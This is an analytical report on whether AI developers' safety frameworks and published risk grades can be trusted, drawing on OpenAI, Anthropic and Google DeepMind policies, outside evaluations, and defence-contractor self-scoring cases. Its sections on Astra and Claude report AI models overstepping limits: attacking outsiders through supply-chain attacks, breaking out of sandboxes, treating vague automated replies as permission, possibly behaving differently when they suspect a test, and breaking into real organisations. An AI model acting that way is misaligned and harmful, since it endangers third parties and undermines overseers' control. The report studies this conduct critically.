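If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

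The argument is about marginal risk, the risk that OpenAI's model adds to what already exists. If criminals can easily use a competitor's equally capable model, strict limits on OpenAI's model may prevent few attacks while making it less useful to everyone else.

The weakness is that several developers could reason this way. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 61% and still be more protective. If every other developer had a similar exception, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful company. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met it.

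Fortune wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it lets OpenAI reduce their safeguards, not abandon them. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. That part of the framework doesn't repeat the requirement for a public announcement, so a competitor's release could influence a decision without OpenAI formally using the clause.

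OpenAI didn't mention the exception when it announced Astra's Critical grade. It claimed instead that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

### Did OpenAI keep its word about Critical models?

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so when it graded Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, and it used the definition from April 2025.

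This failure had one advantage. OpenAI kept the old wording, so nobody can attribute Astra's grade to a threshold rewritten in August to suit the model's results. But version 2 describes only the safeguards that High models need, so OpenAI had to decide which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model when it already had one.

OpenAI published some of those decisions before the designation. On 7 August, it listed stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. On 18 August, it added that no single security failure should give a model unauthorised internet access. It also wanted its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, staff would be expected to pause the activity unless they established within a further 30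 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

OpenAI's commitment to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards is harder to assess. The pause of 7 August covered only work with Astra that didn't meet the stricter controls. Some training and testing of Astra was under way on 18 August. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical grade, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. None of these announcements describes a complete halt.

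OpenAI can argue that it never had to halt everything. It concluded that Astra was Critical only after gathering more evidence, and by then it had published its new controls. The word "specified" also helps the company, because it can specify a safeguard before the safeguard is working. The 2023 rules were stricter on this point because they required sufficient safeguards to be in place by the time a model reached Critical.

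But under this reading, a developer could avoid the halt by waiting to grade a model Critical until it has specified the safeguards. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical to confirming it. There is no evidence that it delayed the grade to avoid a halt, and it did slow its work considerably. Still, the commitment would have been clearer if it had applied as soon as OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical. That would not have been a large change, because Version 2 already requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

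### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

OpenAI gave few details of the next version in its announcement of 18 August 2026. It said it would bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, better reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they work in, and involve outside organisations. It didn't publish new thresholds or a date.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says most of the existing framework dates from 2023. That is fair for the general structure and for one of the routes to Critical in cybersecurity, which OpenAI has never changed, but OpenAI rewrote most of the other thresholds in 2025. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face.

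The attack revealed a weakness that better thresholds alone wouldn't fix. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A framework that focuses on release decisions can miss dangers that arise during testing.

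OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by the end of November 2026, when version 2 was more than 19 months old. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but only to "potentially update" it. Two OpenAI publications from that month concern the same problems as the planned rewrite, but neither replaces the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains how the company contains models during research, monitors them when staff use them, and protects against misuse after release. *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

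### Changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's ASL-3 label refers to a set of protections, so the company can change what the label means by changing the set. On 14 May 2025, it revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections under this narrower definition.

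The change may have been an honest admission that stopping such insiders was too difficult at that stage. But it made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, when outsiders have the most reason to be suspicious. On the other hand, Anthropic had chosen to apply ASL-3 before establishing that the model needed it.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its levels with written safety arguments, saying that tests and safeguards were difficult to specify in advance. It had just struggled to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, which supports that reason. It also means that Anthropic changed its rules soon after a model had come close to a threshold.

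The thresholds for weapons changed too. The older policy grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The newer one has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). This split resembles OpenAI's distinction between making existing threats more common and creating new ones. The threshold names no longer include radiological or nuclear weapons.

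It is unclear whether the new policy is looser overall. A written argument can address dangers that a fixed list of protections would miss, but it also gives Anthropic more room to decide what is enough. The new policy could also make the company's assessments more honest by easing the pressure Holden Karnofsky described. If crossing a threshold no longer triggers a fixed and expensive set of protections, Anthropic has less reason to deny that a model has crossed it.

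Google DeepMind did the opposite of OpenAI on two points. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Flynn and colleagues announced a new Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. In April 2026, a year after OpenAI removed its lower grades, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels below its critical ones.

These additions show that OpenAI could reasonably have chosen differently. The lower step also makes Google DeepMind's scale more informative, but it makes the rules stricter only if reaching it requires the company to act.

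### How to tell learning from evasion

Developers should revise their thresholds as they learn more, so a change isn't suspicious in itself. To distinguish an improvement from an attempt to avoid a grade, it helps to know when the developer made the change, whether it raised or lowered the threshold, what reason the developer gave, and whether the developer also graded older models under the new rules.

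A change is least suspicious if the developer made it before knowing the results of the models it would affect. OpenAI passes this test for Critical in cybersecurity. Its changes in biology are harder to judge. OpenAI (2025) said in February that it was already planning to revise its thresholds, so version 2 wasn't a sudden response to one bad result. But in the same month it warned that its models were close to High in biology. It then released o3 the day after publishing version 2, and graded o3 below High. OpenAI probably knew much of what o3 could do when it finished writing version 2.

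Whether a developer loosens or tightens a threshold matters most when its models are close to it. A company that wanted to avoid high grades would loosen the thresholds its models were close to, and could tighten distant ones without being affected for a while. OpenAI removed a route to High in biology when its models were close to that grade, and tightened Critical in cybersecurity when they were far from it. This is consistent with evasion, but also with an honest attempt to define both grades more clearly. The tighter threshold did eventually have major consequences for OpenAI, because Astra crossed it.

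A good reason for changing a grading system should explain the particular change and apply equally when it works against the company. OpenAI's case against its old post-mitigation tests meets this standard, because a refusal can hide an ability in any model. Its reason for dropping persuasion is weaker, because it never said which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Anthropic's general point about the limits of testing is sound, but it could justify almost any change that gives the company more discretion.

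Grading the same model under both sets of rules is the most direct evidence, because any difference must come from the rules. If a developer graded ten models High under its old rules and only six of them High under its new ones, readers could see that four grades fell without any model becoming safer, and ask whether the new wording justifies it. Version 2 contains no such comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether o3 would have been High in biology under the 2023 thresholds. OpenAI has done something similar with individual tests by publishing Astra's scores on biology tests it had retired.

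OpenAI can make this comparison again after its planned rewrite, because it has already graded Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical under the existing rules. If either model drops to High under the new rules, OpenAI will need to explain which part of the old definition was wrong.

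## Are the published grades more favourable than the evidence?

A company can leave its definitions alone, test in good faith and still publish a grade that is too favourable. Outsiders can check for this rating inflation by comparing the grade with later or independent evidence about the same thing. The comparison is difficult because outside researchers often test a different model from the one the company graded, measure a related ability, or switch off safeguards that the company relied on. Evidence may also arrive after the company has chosen the grade, so a grade that was reasonable at the time may turn out to be wrong.

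Evidence from 2026 allows four such comparisons. Two concern OpenAI's grades for biology and persuasion, and two concern misalignment, where OpenAI and Anthropic use descriptions such as "most aligned" or "low" risk.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In OpenAI's grading, High in biology means that a model can help people with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, and did the same with GPT-5 in August. Both grades were precautionary.

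*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this definition. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

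The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

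The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, but so few finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is only weak evidence that OpenAI was too cautious, because participants spent most of the trial using models that OpenAI had not graded High. They started with several models, including OpenAI's o3, which was graded below High, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The trial therefore mostly supports the lower grade for o3. It is more relevant to Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, because participants had Opus 4 models from the first day.

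Even a trial of GPT-5 with the same result would not have refuted a precautionary grade, because it could not have ruled out a 2.6-fold increase in success. But an increase of that size would have raised completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to about 17%, so most novices would still have failed. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify how large an increase must be to count.

The trial also covered only part of what the threshold describes. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and AI might be more or less helpful with those tasks than with the ones tested. Some participants used AI only in limited ways, such as the 40% of the AI group who never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. People with more practice and a stronger motive might get more out of the same models, although the heavier users in the trial did no better at growing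 cells.

There is better evidence that the tests and expert opinions behind such grades are too cautious. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology tests, including one about virology problems and one about laboratory protocols, subjects OpenAI also tests when it grades models. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 12% to 27%. If tests and experts both overestimate how much novices gain from AI, a company that relies on them will tend to grade risks too high.

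The trial's finding is probably sound for the models of mid-2025. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped to fund the trial, and AI developers would benefit from a finding that their models are harmless, but the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and the funders had no authority over the design. The finding is much weaker evidence about Astra, which OpenAI graded more than a year later.

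### Persuasion after the grades stopped

OpenAI gave its last persuasion grade, a Medium for GPT-4.5, in February 2025. It dropped the category two months later. Medium meant that a model was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and High meant that it matched a "country-wide change agent".

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people much more persuasive than the typical writer. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

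| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

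The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, the researchers let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and a conversation with AI raised it by about 21p.

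AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. OpenAI's examples for its Low and Medium grades were articles, and a tester who compared one AI article with one human article of the same length would probably miss most of this advantage.

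These results put current models well above typical human writing, at least in text conversations. They don't establish that the models would have been graded High, because a national political figure also has a reputation and a large audience and can repeat a message for years, and the experiments measured none of these. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of 1.9 points is small for one person but might matter if a campaign could hold millions of such conversations.

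The larger problem for this comparison is that OpenAI never graded most of the models. The experiments used six models from four companies, including GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released long after it stopped grading persuasion. They also used a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI called a borderline Medium in 2024, but the results in the table average several models. The study therefore can't show that Medium was too low for GPT-4.5, but it does show that models' ability to persuade has become substantial, and readers have no grade for it.

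### Outside tests of Astra

Astra's grade for hacking has held up well. When OpenAI graded the model Critical, its evidence was weakest on hardened targets. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no route deliberately planted for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only an objective, and they devised new techniques to reach it. Astra took a median of 42.6 hours.

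Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A record of 11 out of 11 means Astra's true success rate on this network is very likely above 75%. Astra's result comes close to OpenAI's second route to a Critical grade, a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

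However, a set-up mistake gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to gain themselves. Help Net Security also notes that the network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. The test makes it less likely that OpenAI was too cautious, but it can't show that the grade was too favourable, since Critical is the top of the scale.

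OpenAI's description of Astra's behaviour is harder to defend. The company does not grade alignment, but on 1 September it called Astra its "most aligned model to date". It had built tests in which a model faced a very difficult hacking task and could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

Astra also did better than Sol in a simulation of everyday programming work at OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. That is about six per 10,000 tasks for Astra and 13 for Sol. But Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

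AISI's researchers found the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated hacking tests where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. They measured how often a model reached the most serious stage, attacking outsiders who had no part in the test, for example by trying to slip malicious code into public software. Astra did this in 29% of runs, Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Other AI models simulated every system, so nobody was harmed.

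Both organisations ran their tests without the safeguards that would normally block such behaviour, so safeguards don't explain the disagreement. The difference in targets may explain part of it. OpenAI modelled its test on the attack on Hugging Face and checked whether a model would attack the systems around its task. AISI checked whether it would attack strangers on the internet. A model could learn to avoid the first kind of misbehaviour without learning to avoid the second.

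Astra's greater ability may also have increased its rate in AISI's test. Models sometimes got stuck at an early stage, such as creating a fake account, until time ran out. If Astra and Sol were equally likely to attempt an attack, Astra might still reach the last stage more often because it was better at the earlier ones.

The choice of scenarios probably matters less. Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and used early tests to pick the ten in which Astra misbehaved most often. Even if those ten made up a tenth of the runs behind the 29% figure and every one of those runs ended in an attack, Astra's rate in the other scenarios would be about 21%, more than three times Sol's overall rate.

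Clearer instructions made a large difference. In the ten scenarios, Astra took forbidden actions against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of its runs in these scenarios, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The automated reply was always to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs.

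Souly and colleagues think Astra may have carried out some of the attacks because it suspected that the situation wasn't real, but they still find the behaviour concerning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI's view that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. OpenAI's test results are open to a similar doubt, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

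Astra may well behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse in a few difficult situations. Calling it "most aligned" obscures that possibility, so the description is more favourable than the combined evidence. But OpenAI did disclose at launch that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's. On 9 September, before AISI's results came out, it also added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The headline claim was too broad, but that alone is not evidence that OpenAI was trying to mislead.

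### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic sums up the risk from misalignment in its models in a word or two. It called the risk "very low" when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and "low" when it released Opus 5.5 in September. The later rating is less favourable to Anthropic, but the July rating may have been too favourable.

Between the two ratings, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It reported three incidents on 30 July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The fourth incident had happened in January, but the original search missed its transcripts.

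AISI disclosed another incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, from an exercise in which it compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. Anthropic left the incident out of the September assessment but planned to assess it too.

If Anthropic's staff knew about the July incidents when they wrote "very low", they described the evidence generously; if they didn't, they gave an honest rating based on an incomplete search. The incidents also don't directly establish how misaligned Claude is. In the four that Anthropic reported, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real company while thinking that it is following instructions.

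Anthropic's account of the incidents has changed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode about a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. The complaint is that the letter called the configuration error, rather than misaligned goals, the best explanation.

The number of incidents is also a poor guide to the risk. After finding the fourth one, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. But in most of those transcripts, the model probably never had a chance to attack a real system. The useful figure would be how often models misbehaved when they had that chance. If only 400 of the runs had offered a real opportunity, for example, four incidents would be a rate of 1%.

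In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share weaknesses. If models can recognise tests, the evidence from both earlier and current models might be misleading. Anthropic lists this awareness as a limitation of its assessment.

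METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against the underlying data. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

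METR had much better access when it examined a different danger, the automation of AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessment can therefore be right about the overall danger but too favourable about whether a particular threshold has been crossed.

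Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

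The change from "very low" to "low" has too many possible explanations to count as an admission that the July rating was inflated. Opus 5.5 is a different model from Opus 5, and a more capable model can pose more risk even if it behaves no worse. Anthropic may also have become more cautious after the incidents. Unless the words correspond to probabilities, a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

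### Why these cases can't give a rate of inflation

The comparisons give mixed results, and none reliably measures how far a grade was off. Astra's Critical grade appears separately in the table because it can be checked against evidence specific to it.

| Published rating | Direction of the evidence | Likely size of any error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology, 2025 | Perhaps too cautious | At most one grade, since the alternative was "below High" |
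| OpenAI: Medium in persuasion, 2025 | Unclear | Unknown, because the study mostly covers models without a persuasion grade |
| OpenAI: Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Supports the grade | None apparent |
| OpenAI: Astra "most aligned" | Too favourable | Unknown; one outside test reversed the ranking of Astra and Sol |
| Anthropic: misalignment risk "very low", July 2026 | Unclear, possibly too favourable | Unknown, because the words have no fixed distance between them |

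The clearest sign of inflation is in a description that had no written threshold. OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity grades, which did have thresholds, look accurate or cautious. Two or three examples on each side are too few to show that thresholds stop companies from inflating their grades. The difference may also arise because misalignment is harder to measure than hacking.

These five ratings are also too few to estimate how often ratings are inflated. One is clearly inflated, but even if the five were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

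The grades compared here aren't a random sample, since each is included only because somebody produced outside evidence. Suppose developers publish 100 grades and 10 of them are inflated. Researchers examine five of the inflated ones, because something seemed wrong, and five of the other 90. Half of the grades they examine will be inflated, which is five times the true rate. The bias can also run the other way, because a company that controls access to its models and data may admit outsiders mainly where it expects to do well.

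Grades that are too low are also easier to expose than grades that are too high. To show that a low grade was wrong, a researcher only needs to get the model to do something dangerous. Disproving a high grade requires showing that the model can't do it even with better tools and more effort, which Hong and colleagues couldn't show with 153 people and eight weeks. Published corrections will therefore tend to reveal more grades that were too low than too high, even if developers make both mistakes equally often.

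To estimate how often grades are inflated, researchers would need to draw grades at random and test the same model versions against the same written thresholds. If they checked 50 grades and found 10 inflated, the true rate would probably lie between 10% and 34%.

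## How reliable are organisations' ratings of their own risk management?

Some organisations have rated their own risk management far too favourably, but the evidence doesn't show how common this is. The best evidence comes from US defence contractors, which score their own cybersecurity and report the scores to the government. Officials and consultants later checked some of the scores, and at least two were wrong by more than 200 points on a scale that runs from -203 to 110.

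Most maturity self-ratings use ordered levels instead of a points score. One example is Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which began at Carnegie Mellon University as a way to assess software and engineering work. At level 1, Initial, people improvise. At level 2, Managed, each project plans and tracks its work. At level 3, Defined, the whole organisation follows standard processes. At level 4, Quantitatively Managed, it uses statistics to control those processes, and at level 5, Optimizing, it keeps improving them.

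If these levels were applied to AI incidents, a company at level 1 would work out what to do after something had gone wrong. At level 3, every team would follow the same incident plan, and at level 4 the company would also measure how quickly and reliably the plan worked. The levels describe how an organisation works, not how safe it is, so a company that consistently followed a bad plan could still reach level 3.

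The Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a scale that looks similar, with four tiers called Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. In the 2018 version, NIST warned against treating the tiers as maturity levels, because the right tier depends on an organisation's risks and budget. A small firm with little sensitive data may be right to stay at the second tier. NIST wanted organisations to judge themselves by whether they met their own security targets, and to move up a tier only if that reduced their risk at a reasonable cost.

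### Maturity models for AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework doesn't grade organisations, but in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan and colleagues (2024) propose a questionnaire based on it that scores a company on how many of the recommended activities it carries out, how systematically it does them, and how widely it seeks other people's views. They warn that companies may adopt such practices selectively and use them to make harmful work look legitimate.

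The research organisation MITRE published an AI maturity model with five levels in 2023, but it mainly assesses how ready an organisation is to adopt AI and use it well. A company could reach a high level because it has good data and skilled staff, even if it couldn't control a dangerous model.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has goals instead of levels. By April 2026, the company had marked two as achieved: launching some research projects and finishing an internal report. Anthropic could do both without improving any of its safeguards, so the number of goals achieved is a poor measure of how much safer the company has become.

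### How defence contractors score themselves

Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must meet the 110 security requirements in a NIST document called SP 800-171. The Defense Department's scoring rules, reproduced in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice*, start at 110 and subtract points for each requirement a contractor hasn't met.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example |
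|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Limiting access to authorised users |
| 3 or 5, depending on what is missing | 2 | Multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code |
| 3 | 14 | Encrypting sensitive information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Preventing the reuse of old user names |
| No fixed value | 1 | A written security plan, without which there can be no score |

A contractor that met none of the requirements would lose 313 points, so the lowest possible score is -203. The weights make the score more informative than a simple count, but very different contractors can still get the same result. A contractor scores 60 whether it fails ten of the most serious requirements or 50 of the least serious.

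The rules generally count a partly implemented requirement as unmet, even if the contractor has a plan to finish the work. For example, rolling out multifactor authentication to 75% of users is not enough. One exception is a "temporary deficiency", which counts as met if the contractor has a suitable plan and is making progress. The rules set no time limit for fixing it. A contractor that wants a higher score therefore has a reason to describe its gaps as temporary.

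The Defense Department has "Low" confidence in any score a contractor gives itself. Its confidence rises to "Medium" if trained government staff review the contractor's security plan, and to "High" if they also check that the protections exist, for example by looking at recent scans or watching a demonstration.

### What later checks found

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and the Air Force, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company its score was -142. MORSECORP admitted both facts when it settled a fraud case in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

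A company that scores 104 has lost only six points, while one that scores -142 has lost 252. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* adds that the company had implemented only 22% of the requirements, which leaves about 86 missing. The average requirement is worth just under three points, so the consultant's two findings are consistent with each other.

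MORSECORP's security could have deteriorated in the 18 months between the two scores, but that is unlikely to explain a 246-point gap. The company also admitted that it had never fully implemented the requirements from January 2018 to February 2023. Until the day it filed the score of 104, it had no consolidated security plan, which the scoring rules require.

These admissions don't establish that anyone at MORSECORP knew the score was wrong when they filed it. It is harder to excuse the company for leaving the score of 104 in the government's database for about 11 months after the consultant's warning in July 2022. The company didn't change it until three months after it received a subpoena.

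The gap was even larger at LOGZONE, a Navy contractor. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) reports that the company gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021 and that government assessors gave it -170 in February 2024. The scores are more than two years apart, so the difference between them doesn't exactly measure the error in the 2021 score. But a company that had met all 110 requirements would have had to stop meeting most of them to fall that far.

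The case against Georgia Tech concerned what the score covered. The university and its research corporation filed a score of 98 for the whole campus in December 2020. The government alleged that no campus-wide computer system existed, and that the score described a "fictitious" environment instead of any system that would hold the protected information. It also alleged that one laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research did not run antivirus software until December 2021. The research corporation paid $875,000, but the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* notes that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

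Some contractors allegedly avoided giving a proper score. In November 2026, ILC Dover and its sister company ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million, without admitting liability, to settle government allegations that Astrospace had filed no current assessment and that ILC Dover's did not meet the rules. Consultants had found gaps that would have meant scores of -59 in 2018 and 21 in 2024, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

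### Are these cases typical?

Whistleblowers started the cases against MORSECORP, Georgia Tech and ILC, and received between about $200,000 and $2.35 million each. An employee has more reason to sue when the gap between the reported and correct scores is large and the contracts are valuable, so lawsuits will tend to expose the worst errors. About 20,000 companies had filed scores by the middle of 2022. A handful of cases could arise whether 200 or 10,000 of those scores were badly inflated, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

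A 2023 report by the Defense Department's inspector general has the same limitation. It described common weaknesses in contractors' cybersecurity, but it followed work on five fraud investigations. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) says that investigators uniformly found the contractors' claims to be inaccurate, which is unsurprising because these contractors were already under suspicion.

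The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) was not limited to suspected fraud. The auditors selected 26 of 12,075 contractors, found that 17 were unsuitable for the audit, and identified deficiencies at all nine they assessed. The audit can't show how often contractors' self-scores were inflated, because the auditors didn't choose the nine at random and examined their security before the government required self-scores. If the nine had been a random sample, the results would suggest that at least two-thirds of contractors had some deficiency.

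The closest thing to a broad check is a set of about 300 assessments that the Defense Contract Management Agency began in 2019. John Ellis, an official at the agency, said only about 25% of the companies fully met the 110 requirements, according to Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*. He contrasted this with the many very high scores contractors had filed, which he worried gave both companies and the government a false sense of security.

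Ellis's comparison is weaker evidence of inflated scores than it seems, because a company that misses one minor requirement scores 109 but isn't fully compliant. In principle, 75% of contractors could fall short of full compliance while almost all of them honestly reported scores above 100. Some were much further from compliance, including one that Ellis placed in the "negative 200 range", but the 25% figure doesn't show how many. The article also doesn't explain how the agency chose the 300 companies. To measure inflation, the agency would need to compare the filed and assessed scores for a random sample of contractors. It should already have many of these pairs of scores, because its most thorough assessments begin with the contractor's own score.

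CyberSheath, which sells cybersecurity services to US defense contractors, commissioned a survey of 302 of them in May 2026. Their average self-score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate had fallen from 89% to 65%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). An average of 51 also means that many contractors admit to serious gaps.

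Confidence may have fallen because some contractors preparing for an outside assessment found mistakes they had previously missed, rather than because the scores became less accurate. In May, contractors still expected the government to require these assessments from November, a plan it suspended in July.

### How a wrong score can be an honest mistake

Suppose a small manufacturer honestly gives itself 110 when the correct score is 98. It has a policy on scanning its systems for vulnerabilities, but nobody has run a scan, so it should lose 5 points. It should lose 3 more because only administrators and remote workers use multifactor authentication, although everyone else will start in the summer. It encrypts sensitive files with an approved method, but the software isn't on the government's list of validated products, so it should lose another 3. It should lose the last point because staff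 have never tested its incident plan.

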